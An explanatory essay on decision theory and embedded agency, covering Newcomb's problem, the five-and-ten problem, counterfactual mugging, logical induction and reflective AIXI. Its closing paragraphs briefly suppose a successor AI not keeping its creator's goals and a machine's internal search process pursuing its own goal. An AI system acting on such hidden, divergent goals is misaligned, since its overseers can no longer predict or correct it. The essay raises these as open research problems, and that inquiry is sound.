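The best-known test case for decision rules is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent can take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. Suppose she cares only about money and thinks he is right 99% of the time, whichever she chooses.

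The evidential rule uses the probability of the million *given* each act:

U(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

U(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

In Newcomb's problem, the evidential rule recommends taking one box. The causal rule evaluates each act by what it would bring about, and nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque box. Imaging is one way to calculate what an act would bring about.

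| World | Her credence | Conditional on taking both | Imaged on taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes one box, million there | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| She takes one box, no million | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| She takes both, million there | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| She takes both, no million | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Conditioning on her taking both boxes discards the worlds in which she takes one box and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Imaging instead moves the probability of each discarded world to the most similar remaining worlds, here those where the opaque box has the same contents. Taking both boxes then has a causal expected utility of 501,000, and taking one box has 500,000. These values depend on her credence that the opaque box contains the million, but taking both is always better by 1,000.

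People who take one box tend to end up richer, and some philosophers think this shows that taking one box is rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal decision theorists reply that Newcomb's problem is unusual because it rewards irrationality. An agent who takes one box leaves $1,000 behind, whatever the predictor has done.

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* treats these as two rules an agent could follow within the Jeffrey–Bolker framework. This is right, but the causal rule requires more than the framework provides. To use imaging, she needs a view, reflecting her causal beliefs, about which worlds are most similar. She also needs a unique probability function, which Bolker's theorem doesn't guarantee. Without one, the causal rule can select different options under different descriptions of the same preferences, though the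 evidential rule can't. (Newcomb's problem is an exception, because taking both boxes is better in each state on every description.) To follow the causal rule, she therefore needs something like Joyce's ranking of propositions by likelihood.

*Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) points out that the familiar counterexamples to a naive evidential theory involve violations of the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms for preference. We can avoid a conflict by taking the axioms to govern preferences about *news*. A causal decision theorist can then consistently prefer to learn that she will take one box and still choose both. But this means we can't infer the preferences in Bolker's theorem directly from her choices.

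### If she already knows her own mind

In the early 1980s, the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that the two rules recommend the same choice in Newcomb's problem, at least for an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires. Huttegger introduces the idea by supposing that you feel a tickle in your little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once you have noticed whether you feel the tickle, your choice gives you no further evidence about the million, so even the evidential rule recommends taking both boxes.

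Eells thought that a sophisticated agent always has something that works like the tickle, namely her knowledge of her own attitudes. His argument has four steps:

1. The predictor can succeed only because something about the agent causes both her choice and his prediction.
2. If she is rational, this common cause affects her choice only by giving her certain beliefs and desires.
3. She knows what those beliefs and desires are, and she accepts the second step.
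4. Her choice therefore gives her no further evidence about the prediction.

If her credence in the million is p whichever option she takes, one box is worth 1,000,000p and both are worth 1,000,000p + 1,000.

Brian Skyrms found a difficulty with this when he modelled her deliberation. In his model, her credence moves towards whichever option currently has the higher desirability, and her act becomes weaker evidence about the million as she becomes more certain what she will do. If she starts out undecided, taking one box looks better, so she leans towards it. But it is better only while the probability of the million given one box exceeds its probability given both by more than 0.001, because 0.001 × $1,000,000 is the $1,000 she would give up. When the difference shrinks to 0.001, the options look equally good and her credence stops moving, so she is nearly sure that she will take one box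 but never becomes certain.

Huttegger shows that she gets stuck only because she stops learning about herself when the options look equal. If she keeps learning, the correlation between her act and the million fades, taking both boxes looks better, and she ends up certain she will take both. But if she believes the predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions, her act may remain evidence about the million, and she may take one box. Huttegger describes such an agent as lacking "integrity" in her own eyes, because she thinks something besides her credences, her desires and her decision rule influences what she does.

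In a related objection, David Lewis accepted that Newcomb's problem can't arise for a fully rational agent who knows herself, but thought that decision theory should also guide people who are only partly rational. Huttegger replies that we should compare the best versions of the two theories, which is fair if we want to know which rule is better. But an agent who regards herself as part of the world should expect some causes of her choices to be hidden from her, and someone who had scanned her brain might well know about them. Eells's argument is therefore least secure for the kind of agent that subjective naturalism describes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard Sobel also objects that even when the evidential rule gives the right recommendation, it doesn't give it for the right reasons.

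The argument also has a problem when she is certain what she will do. If she gives taking both boxes a probability of zero, the probability of the million given that she takes both is undefined. Huttegger defines it by continuity, using its values when her probability of taking both is very small but not yet zero. This is a sensible way to evaluate an option she has just finished considering, but it is less helpful if her reasons for ruling the option out were bad.

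### Taking $5 when $10 is on offer

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about how much money she gets. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that reasons about this choice by proving things about its own source code. It searches for proofs of statements of the form

if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y,

where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes $5. If it doesn't find one in the time available, it takes $10. Since each note is worth what is printed on it, we would expect the search to fail.

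If the search is long enough, the program always takes $5. The explanation uses **Löb's theorem**, which says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. Let P be the statement "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose P is provable. A long enough search will then find a proof.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the program takes $5.
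3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It doesn't take $10, so the second half of P is true as well. In standard logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. The program's own system can prove this.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The program finds the proof and takes $5.

Every step is valid, and the program never proves anything false. "If I take $10, I get $0" is true only because the program takes $5. More thinking won't correct the error, because the proof will still be valid.

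The program is biased, because it takes $5 when it finds a suitable proof and $10 otherwise. A fairer program would look for any proof about what both notes are worth and take the better one. In a universe this simple, it would take $10, because the correct proof is very short. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that a misleading proof can also be short, and needn't get much longer when the universe becomes harder to predict. In a complicated universe, even the fairer program may find the misleading proof first.

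A Jeffrey–Bolker agent isn't vulnerable to this exact argument, because desirability depends on conditional probability and not on whether an "if … then" statement is true. If her credence that she will take $10 is ε, and she is sure that the note is worth $10, then

U(I take $10) = 10ε / ε = 10,

however small ε is. But if ε is zero, the formula gives 0/0, and taking $10 has no desirability at all.

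Suppose that for some bad reason she starts out certain that she will take $5. Taking $5 is then the only option with a desirability, so the rule "take the option with the highest desirability" recommends it. She takes $5, as she expected, and nothing that happens gives her reason to think she made a mistake.

Any theory that evaluates acts by conditioning on them, austere or not, has this problem, because it has to divide by their probabilities. But austerity blocks an easy solution, which would be to leave "I take $10" in the model and stipulate a value for it.

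Herrmann's account of deliberation suggests a better solution, which is for her to compare the notes while she still gives some credence to taking each. If she then becomes certain that she will take $10, her certainty is the result of the comparison. The agent who starts out certain of taking $5 never makes the comparison. She also fails Herrmann's tests for control, because nothing she could learn would make her take $10. The tests therefore identify something wrong with her, but they don't explain how she could put it right. (Whether she could still take the $10 is the question on which Herrmann disagrees with Joyce and Hájek.)

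People have no trouble taking the $10. Demski and Garrabrant note that someone who knows she will take it may have an absurd idea of what taking the $5 would involve, such as "I'd have to be blind!" This does no harm, because she still sees that taking the $5 would be worse. They present the problem as a sign that we can't yet explain what people are doing when they get such an easy choice right, rather than as a prediction about how intelligent machines will fail.

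### Keeping the other option possible

The simplest remedy is for the agent never to be certain what she will do. But a little doubt may not be enough. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent who almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged her circuits. To adapt this to the two notes, suppose the damage would cost her $1,000 and her credences are as follows.

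| | She takes $5 | She takes $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits intact | 0.9899 | 0.0001 |
| Circuits damaged | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |

If she takes $10, her circuits are almost certainly damaged, so taking $10 has a desirability of about −970, compared with about 0 for taking $5. The evidential rule therefore recommends $5, even though taking $10 wouldn't cause the damage.

Imaging solves this version of the problem. It moves the probability of worlds where she takes $5 with intact circuits to worlds where she takes $10 with intact circuits. The probability of damage is then 0.01 whichever note she takes, so taking $10 is worth 10 − 10 = 0 and taking $5 is worth 5 − 10 = −5.

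But imaging depends on the top right-hand cell of the table having some probability. Suppose she becomes certain that she won't take $10 while her circuits are intact, and the 0.0001 moves to the cell on its left. In every remaining world where she takes $10, her circuits are damaged, so imaging has to move all the probability to those worlds. Taking $10 is then worth 10 − 1,000 = −990, and the causal rule also recommends $5. If she is certain that she won't take $10 in *any* circumstances, there are no remaining worlds to which imaging can move the probability.

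Other versions of the causal rule have the same difficulty. Lewis's version requires the desirability of taking $10 in combination with each hypothesis about what depends on her acts, and these combinations are also impossible for her. An earlier version by Robert Stalnaker uses the probabilities of conditionals such as "if I took $10, I would get $10". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his analysis counts a conditional as true if its first part is true in no world. Both that conditional and "if I took $10, I would get $0" would then be true.

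We could give her a second, larger set of worlds, which she uses only for imaging. This would produce the right answer but would violate austerity. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* concedes that some causal theories built on Jeffrey and Bolker's framework would conflict with a strict reading of austerity, but says they would still be more austere than Savage's. That seems right, because the extra worlds needed here are ones in which she picks up a different banknote, whereas Savage's theory requires worlds in which a coin toss starts a war.

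Random exploration fits better with austerity. The agent takes each option with at least some small probability, so she considers all of them possible, and "I take $10 with intact circuits" always has a positive probability. She can also learn from experience what each option leads to if she faces similar choices often enough. If she picks the wrong note once in every hundred choices, exploring costs her an average of five cents per choice.

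Exploration works only if she can't predict when she is about to explore. Otherwise she could treat it as a special case and learn nothing about her ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that she do something else whenever she is too sure what she will do. This makes her rather like the diner who defies every prediction about her wine, so she too has to be unsure of something, perhaps the outcome of her own calculations.

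Exploration can also be harmful when one of the options is disastrous, and it sometimes misleads her. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read her source code. He won't hire anyone who steals as a matter of policy, but he may fail to foresee a single random theft, or may not think it worth punishing. Her experiments will therefore suggest that stealing benefits her, since they show her only what happens when she steals unpredictably, when she needs to know what would happen if stealing were her policy.

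### When she has ruled out an observation

So far, the missing possibilities have been acts, but an agent can also rule out something she might have observed, as in Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails.

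Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, an austere agent's model no longer includes heads. Paying has a desirability of −100 and refusing has 0, so refusing is better under the evidential rule. It is also better under the causal rule, because paying now doesn't cause anything good.

She refuses because she evaluates her options using what she now knows. Austerity doesn't cause the refusal, since it only removes possibilities that already make no difference to her evaluation. If we left heads in the model with a probability of zero, it would have no weight in either calculation, and an agent who followed Savage's theory and updated on tails would also refuse.

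In the comments on Nesov's post, one reader defended paying by arguing that if you want to be the sort of person who pays when asked, you have to pay when someone asks. Another answered that the coin has already landed, so you can no longer win the $10,000. A third invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who *wouldn't* have paid Omega. The value of the policy therefore depends on which predictors you expected to meet. With Nesov's figures, a policy of paying is better if the probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is below about one third.

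Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game that poses the same puzzle without a superhuman predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if Bob knows that she always shows low cards, he will infer that any card she hides is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never showed her card, Bob would always say 1/2, and she would lose only 25 cents. To keep a high card secret, she has to be willing to hide a low one too, but once she has seen a low card, "my card is high" is no longer in her model.

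**Updateless decision theory** recommends doing whatever would have seemed wisest beforehand, so an agent who follows it hides the card and pays Omega. The rule uses the probabilities she had before the toss, which an austere model of her after the toss doesn't include. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework is therefore less neutral between decision rules than the comparison of the evidential and causal rules suggests. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the updateless rule makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation, but an agent smaller than her world will sometimes think of new possibilities.

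Transparent Newcomb is similar, except that the agent can see into both boxes before she chooses. The predictor puts in the million if he expects her to leave the $1,000 behind when she sees it. Suppose again that he is right 99% of the time. A policy of leaving the $1,000 is worth about $990,000, and a policy of always taking both boxes is worth $11,000. But if she sees the million, she is certain it is there, and both rules then recommend taking both boxes, for $1,001,000. An agent who follows either rule will therefore usually find the second box empty.

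In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz discusses a theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that recommends leaving the $1,000, and he calls its advice in this case "insane". He also asks why the theory has an agent suppose something mathematically false about what her decision procedure recommends, when she could suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a given option. An austere agent could make Schwarz's supposition as long as she wasn't certain what kind of agent she was.

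If she thinks the predictor is never wrong, she can infer from seeing the million that she will leave the $1,000. "I take both boxes" then has probability zero and disappears from her model, so the evidential rule can only recommend taking one box. The agent in the five-and-ten problem ended up with $5 in the same way, but here the missing option gets her the million.

### Can she learn for next time?

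A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* said that austerity seems to have a "weird relationship" with counterfactuals. The authors replied that they see this as an advantage. They treat "I should have entered the other room" as a lesson for later choices, provided the agent considers one choice informative about the others. They accept that some uses of counterfactuals don't fit this pattern.

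Another commenter was more worried about counterfactual mugging and transparent Newcomb. As this commenter understood the reply, an austere agent would get no more than $1,000 the first time she faced transparent Newcomb, and would then learn to change her decision theory to do better in future. She would become something like "son-of-CDT", the agent a causal decision theorist would turn herself into if she could. The authors had written their reply before this objection was raised, and the discussion contains no answer to it.

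Their reply works well if the problem will recur. Suppose Omega comes back every week and bases its predictions on what the agent has done before. Next week's coin could land heads, so her model includes heads again. If paying $100 today raises the probability that Omega will predict payment next week by two percentage points, her expected gain next week is 0.5 × $10,000 × 0.02 = $100. If the increase is larger, she should pay, and she can work this out without considering anything she has ruled out. Similarly, if she finds an empty box in transparent Newcomb, "I should have been someone who leaves the $1,000" is good advice about what to become before the next prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about the original Newcomb problem, where causal decision theorists can recommend cultivating a disposition to take one box while still regarding one-boxing as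 irrational.

But *Counterfactual Mugging* rules out these ways of benefiting from the lesson. You hear about the game only after the coin has landed, so you can't commit yourself in advance. You will never meet Omega again, so the lesson can't improve a later choice either. The authors could say that you should refuse, and many causal and evidential decision theorists would agree. But they can't claim to have recast the reasoning of someone who pays, because she is reasoning about the $10,000 she would have received if the coin had landed heads.

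An austere agent could still pay. Her model can include the fact that a policy of paying would have seemed worth $4,950 before the toss, and she may want to act as her earlier self would have wished. If doing so matters more to her than $100, paying has the higher desirability. But she would then be paying to satisfy a desire she has now, and an agent without that desire would have no reason to pay.

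## Could a physical machine be a Jeffrey–Bolker agent?

An agent has to store her picture of the world in something, such as a brain or a computer, with limited memory and speed. Bolker's theorem describes an agent with preferences over a complete, atomless algebra, and no physical machine could hold that many preferences.

### Too many propositions

Any possible proposition in an atomless algebra can be split into two possible propositions that can't both be true. Setting one half aside and splitting the other, over and over, gives an infinite list of possible propositions, no two of which can be true together. Because the algebra is also complete, each selection from the list, finite or infinite, corresponds to a different proposition, which says that something in the selection is true. There are uncountably many selections but only countably many finite strings of symbols. Most of the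 propositions therefore have no name, so nobody could type them into a computer to test its preferences between them.

Finite algebras can be too big as well. Suppose a delivery robot has beliefs about 300 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the lift is working and whether room 12 is locked. These questions have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of answers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and each set of combinations is a proposition.

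The robot can calculate credences instead of storing one for each proposition, just as a calculator doesn't store every sum. If it treats the 300 questions as independent, it can store 300 numbers and calculate the rest from them, but no known method can calculate all the rest quickly. Whether the robot *has* a preference that it would need a billion years to work out depends on what we mean by having one. Even if it does, a rule for calculating credences can't cover propositions that have no name.

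### Extending a finite set of preferences

The usual response is to count the agent's preferences as coherent, even if they are few and incomplete, as long as they could be extended to a complete ranking that satisfies the axioms.

Suppose the robot ranks three propositions: "the parcel arrives early", "the parcel arrives late" and "the parcel arrives early or late". If it ranks "early or late" first, no extension exists, because averaging requires "early or late" to lie between the other two. If it ranks "early" first, "early or late" second and "late" last, there are many extensions. In some, the parcel is almost certain to be early, and in others, almost certain to be late.

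The atomless algebra is easy to supply. Suppose the robot's preferences fit some credences and desirabilities on a finite algebra, and only the impossible proposition has probability zero. As in the earlier example of two worlds, we can add an endless series of coin tosses, here fair, independent of everything else and irrelevant to what the robot values. Once we add the limits that completeness requires, the enlarged ranking satisfies Bolker's axioms and agrees with the robot's original preferences.

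This shows that the robot's preferences don't conflict with the theory, but it doesn't give the robot the preferences in the extension, most of which concern coin tosses it has never considered. Subjective naturalism doesn't require a model to include propositions about these tosses, since the robot doesn't think about them, but it allows them, since the robot doesn't regard them as impossible. But if different extensions give different credences, and nothing about the robot favours one of them, then the theory doesn't determine what the robot believes.

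For a finite agent, assuming the averaging formula is simpler than deriving it from preferences, as a commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* recommended. The formula doesn't require an infinite algebra, so a robot with a few dozen propositions could satisfy it exactly. The robot would be a Jeffrey agent but not a Jeffrey–Bolker agent, and we might find its credences and desirabilities by inspecting its memory.

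Real machines may also have preferences that no extension can repair. Another commenter wanted to describe agents that start with incomplete or cyclic preferences and modify themselves until they are rational. The authors replied that we can weaken the axioms and still rank propositions in a single algebra. They pointed to Bradley's work on incomplete attitudes and to measures of how incoherent an agent is. But they didn't know of a version of Jeffrey and Bolker's theory for cyclic preferences outside the study of how groups combine their members' preferences.

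### Not knowing what follows from what you know

Even a finite agent has to do a lot of reasoning to be coherent. Suppose someone offers a woman $10 if 8,191 is prime. It is, so in standard probability theory "8,191 is prime" is true in every possible world, and she must be certain of it before doing any arithmetic. Philosophers call this assumption **logical omniscience**.

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed replacing logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows. The woman can then have some "personally possible" worlds in which 8,191 is prime and others in which it isn't. She rules worlds out as she tests divisors, and once she has tried all 24 primes below 90, only the worlds in which it is prime remain. The economist Barton Lipman later showed how to infer such worlds from an agent's preferences. Herrmann's ideal reasoner has them too, so she can be unsure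 of a calculation she hasn't finished.

But this removes only part of the idealisation. The woman's propositions still form an algebra, so she has to reason perfectly with "not", "and" and "or". Suppose her algebra contains a proposition for each digit in each square of a sudoku. The rules and the printed clues imply the solution by "not", "and" and "or" alone, so she would have to be certain of the solution as soon as she was certain of the clues. We could add worlds in which those three words don't follow the usual laws of logic, but her propositions would then no longer form the sort of algebra that Bolker's theorem needs.

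Personally possible worlds also place no limit on how badly she can reason. For example, she could be 99% confident that 8,191 is divisible by 7 and never check.

**Logical induction**, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, addresses both problems by judging an agent's credences over time. We treat her credence in each sentence as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. If tickets for a sentence and its negation together cost 80 cents, a trader can buy both and make 20 cents. The agent is a **logical inductor** if no trader whose strategy can be computed reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

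Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this condition. They also proved that any logical inductor's credences converge, that the limiting credences obey the laws of probability, and that the credence in every provable sentence approaches 1. If a fast program can generate a series of provable sentences, the inductor eventually assigns them high credence before it has proofs of them.

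The known algorithm that meets this guarantee is far too slow to use, and the theorem sets no practical limit on how long the agent's credences may stay bad. Her credences may be incoherent on any particular day, so she isn't yet a Jeffrey–Bolker agent, and Jeffrey–Bolker theory describes what her credences would approach if she could think forever.

### Valuing events without valuing whole worlds

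Demski (2020) argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, despite its infinite algebra, is closer to how a limited agent thinks than the usual alternative, which he calls **reductive utility**. Under reductive utility, a possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and an agent's preferences are a computable function that assigns a number to each world. If she cares about beauty, the function must detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks.

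In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, the agent values events directly. She starts from what she can think about, so tables and chairs can be as basic to her as quarks. The theory does not require complete worlds, and an atomless algebra has none.

Demski's main example is a button that the agent can push on any day. Her utility is 10 if she ever pushes it and −10 if she never does. This utility isn't computable as a function of complete worlds. Suppose a program reads through the history of a world in which she never pushes the button. However many days it has read, the utility could still be 10 or −10 based on what it has read, so it can never output a value.

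But an agent who values events needs only a credence that she will eventually push the button. Suppose her initial credence is 1/4 that she never will, and 3/4 × 1/2ⁿ that she will push it on day n. After k days without a push, her credence that she will ever push it is 3/(3 + 2ᵏ).

| Days without a push | Credence that she will ever push it | Desirability of her situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 5 |
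| 3 | 0.27 | −4.5 |
| 10 | 0.003 | −9.9 |

These values are easy to compute. Pushing the button now is always worth 10, so she should push it at once.

A reviewer of Demski's essay replied that easy cases like this one may be rare. Suppose we choose a computer program at random, by tossing a coin for each bit, and the button gets pushed on day n if the program stops after n steps. We can compute the probability of a push on any particular day by checking which programs stop after that many steps. But the probability that the button ever gets pushed is Chaitin's constant Ω, which no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy. The desirability of the initial situation is 10Ω − 10(1 − Ω) = 20Ω − 10, which isn't computable either. Replacing worlds with events therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent can work out her own preferences.

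Demski prefers a version of his view based on logical induction, in which the agent uses her current best estimate of such quantities. He accepts that her estimates may never become accurate, because logical induction doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about whether programs stop. If waiting has some benefit, she might put off pushing the button forever while still believing that she will eventually push it.

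The reviewer also questioned whether we need uncomputable utilities, and thought that Jeffrey and Bolker only hint at how an agent can have preferences about people or beauty before she knows any physics. A full solution would have to specify the language of her propositions and how she revises their desirability as she learns. The reviewer preferred infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that keeps utility functions but changes how the agent averages over possibilities.

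Demski later said he had set up a false dichotomy for illustration and was making three points: beliefs can apply directly to events, utilities can too, and uncomputable utilities then look less strange. The reviewer's example undermines only the third. The other two seem sound, but they are a weaker criticism of utility functions than they first appear. A utility function on worlds can be a short rule, so an agent can use one without imagining every world, much as we can square numbers we have never thought of. The real advantage of applying beliefs and utilities to events is that the agent doesn't need a vocabulary that describes everything.

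### Why the machine can't contain a full model of its world

Counting states shows why that advantage matters. Suppose a machine has n bits of memory, and the rest of its world has m bits that can vary independently. The machine can be in 2ⁿ states and the whole world in 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ. If m is at least 1, each state of the machine is compatible with more than one state of the world, so its memory can't record exactly which state the world is in. Demski and Garrabrant point out that dualistic agents avoid this problem because the theory requires them to be larger than their environments.

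The argument assumes that the rest of the world varies independently. But if the world follows simple laws from a simple starting point, a short program might describe all of it, including the machine that stores the program. Self-reference doesn't prevent this, because Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computer science, allows a program to obtain its own source code.

If the machine tried to predict what it will do tomorrow by simulating its world in full detail, it would have to simulate itself running the simulation, which would include another simulation, and so on. It couldn't finish before tomorrow, so it has to use coarser propositions, such as "I finish my deliveries by noon", and leave out most of its own workings.

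### Agents that are among their own hypotheses

Several researchers have tried to define an embedded agent mathematically by modifying AIXI. None of AIXI's hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI, so in such a world it lacks a **grain of truth**. Game theorists say an agent has a grain of truth if it gives the truth positive probability. Blackwell and Dubins proved that such an agent will, with probability 1, come to predict the future as accurately as someone who knew the true probabilities.

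Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct change, which they call **joint AIXI**. The agent treats its actions and percepts as a single sequence and looks for programs that could have generated the whole sequence. Programs that predicted its past actions well then get more weight when it predicts what it will perceive, so it uses its own behaviour as evidence about its environment.

This can fail in a very simple environment. Suppose the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 at each step, and the environment always returns the digit the agent just output. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct run of echoes shrinks towards zero. Ordinary AIXI always assigns that run at least a fixed positive probability, because one of its hypotheses is that the environment repeats its actions.

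The proof relies on a sequence of actions that is chosen by an adversary and that no computer program can generate. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions, and nobody knows whether it would produce a sequence like this. AIXI's predicted probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that if we rescale these probabilities to add up to 1, joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic environment, even when an adversary chooses the actions. Whether this extends to environments with randomness is an open question.

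The other main approach uses the reflective oracles mentioned earlier, which answer questions of the form "is the probability that this machine outputs 1 greater than p?" Meulemans and colleagues give the example of a machine that asks whether it is more than 50% likely to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be wrong. It has to answer at random, with equal chances, so that the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that an oracle can answer every such question consistently.

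If an AIXI-like agent can consult this oracle, and its hypotheses include every machine that can do so, then its hypotheses include worlds that contain the agent. Wyeth and Hutter consider this **reflective AIXI** an excellent approach to embeddedness. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can make successive guesses that approach each correct answer, though it can't tell how close they are. No one has shown that AIXI itself is limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter say the main limitation of reflective AIXI, and a serious one, is that it still needs unlimited computation.

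Meulemans and colleagues designed an alternative, the **reflective universal inductor**. It is a weighted mixture of all programs of a certain kind, each of which can query the mixture's predictions. They prove that for every suitable starting set of weights, at least one consistent mixture exists. They also prove that the mixture's predictions become accurate with probability 1 in any universe that one of these programs generates, including universes with agents that use the mixture to predict themselves and each other.

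| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What agents can ask | How likely a given machine is to output 1 | How likely the mixture considers the next digit |
| Starting weights | Can differ between agents | The same for every agent |
| Planning | Can look ahead without limit | Looks ahead a fixed number of steps |
| Programs that never answer | The oracle can assign their missing probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily | Add nothing to the prediction |

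In both constructions, as with a Jeffrey–Bolker agent, one probability function covers the agent's acts and everything else, and the agent evaluates an act by conditioning on it. In the mixture, every finite history has positive probability, because some program prints it. The agent's model therefore never excludes any of its options, whereas "I take $10" was excluded in the five-and-ten problem. But the agent has to regard every finite history as possible, including ones that an austere agent might have ruled out.

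An agent can also give an option positive probability and still find it unattractive. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, there are beliefs on which following that policy is the agent's best response. For example, the agent may believe that deviating from the policy would be evidence that it lives in a universe with very low rewards. Since it never deviates, it never finds out that it is wrong. This resembles the earlier case where taking the $10 note was evidence of damaged circuits.

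The mixture also doesn't quite fit Bolker's theorem, which requires a complete algebra with no atoms. If a program generates an endless history without using any randomness, the mixture gives that whole history positive probability. In a complete algebra, the history would then be an atom, an element that can't be divided further. Adding irrelevant coin tosses would fix this, as it did for the delivery robot. The need for an oracle is harder to fix. These results show that an ideal agent can consistently belong to a world that it has beliefs about, but those worlds contain an oracle, which no engineer could build.

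### Does deliberation need copies?

Physics may impose further conditions on agents, besides limits on memory and time. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, argue that some kinds of physical system can't be agents at all. They assume that an agent must be able to do three things:

- build a model of the world, including its own place in it
- use the model to evaluate the likely consequences of different actions
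- reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility.

Someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus has to take in information about the weather and the buses, then use it at least twice, once to imagine walking and once to imagine taking the bus. Adlam and colleagues describe this as making a copy of her world-model for each action. Computers and brains copy information so easily that we hardly notice it.

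In quantum mechanics, the no-cloning theorem implies that no process can copy an arbitrary unknown state. A purely quantum agent therefore couldn't copy information from its environment into a model, or copy the model to compare actions. It could swap a state out of the environment, but then the state would no longer be there to act on. With an unlimited supply of identical copies, it could simulate each action, but Adlam and colleagues argue that it still couldn't reliably carry out the best one, because the linearity of quantum evolution prevents any purely quantum process from comparing the simulations and acting on the result. They also find approximate copying too inaccurate or too limited.

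Adlam and colleagues call a system "purely quantum" if it never undergoes decoherence, the process by which interactions with the surroundings give large objects stable, copyable properties. Ordinary brains and computers undergo decoherence all the time, so the argument doesn't rule them out as agents. The argument also depends on the three conditions, which they don't claim are the only way to define agency. A thermostat, for example, acts without comparing alternatives.

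In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, the desirabilities of walking and taking the bus are two values of one function, and the agent doesn't explicitly copy anything. But a machine that calculated those values would have to consult its credences about the weather for both, and still have them afterwards. If Adlam and colleagues are right, it needs a record that survives being read. This requirement isn't in the axioms because they describe the agent's preferences, not how anything could produce them.

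### Is subjective naturalism too weak?

As we saw at the start, a woman who believes she is an immaterial spirit can meet both of subjective naturalism's conditions. Yet she may think of her body the way a player thinks of a video game character, which is almost exactly the dualistic view that embedded agency was meant to replace.

Other odd cases also pass. An agent who never thought about herself would satisfy richness even if her model left her out, because the model has to cover only what she reasons about. An agent could also be wildly wrong about her own abilities and still qualify. None of the problems about memory, computation or copying would disqualify her either.

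The reply is that the two conditions were never meant to be sufficient. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* presents them as two constraints among others, and as a way of making *certain* requirements of embedded agency precise. It says explicitly that Jeffrey and Bolker's theory doesn't solve every problem of embedded agency. For Herrmann's purposes, a framework only has to *allow* an agent to see herself as both a decision-maker and part of nature, and it doesn't matter that the same framework also allows another agent to think she is a spirit. Savage's theory fails both agents, because it doesn't let either have a credence about what she will do.

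This seems a good defence of the conditions, but a weaker defence of their name. A framework that suits the woman who thinks she is a spirit as well as it suits the physicist is neutral about naturalism. We could add a third condition, that the agent believes the same laws govern her as everything else, which would rule out the woman. But this condition would still be about what an agent believes, and it wouldn't help us learn whether a machine could have those beliefs.

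The Jeffrey–Bolker framework is relevant to only two of Demski and Garrabrant's four problem areas, decision theory and embedded world-models. Even in these areas, it doesn't explain how an agent could build a good model of a world much larger than she is.

The framework does not address robust delegation or subsystem alignment. An agent building a more intelligent successor can have a credence in "my successor will keep my goals", and she can care a great deal about whether it is true. But the axioms give her no method for judging a mind that reasons in ways she can't follow.

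They don't help with conflicts inside the agent either. She can suspect that a search process she has started is pursuing its own goal, and her algebra can include that suspicion. But the theory represents her with a single preference ranking. If two parts of a machine have different goals and take turns controlling it, the machine as a whole may have no ranking that satisfies the axioms, and the theory then gives no account of what it will do.
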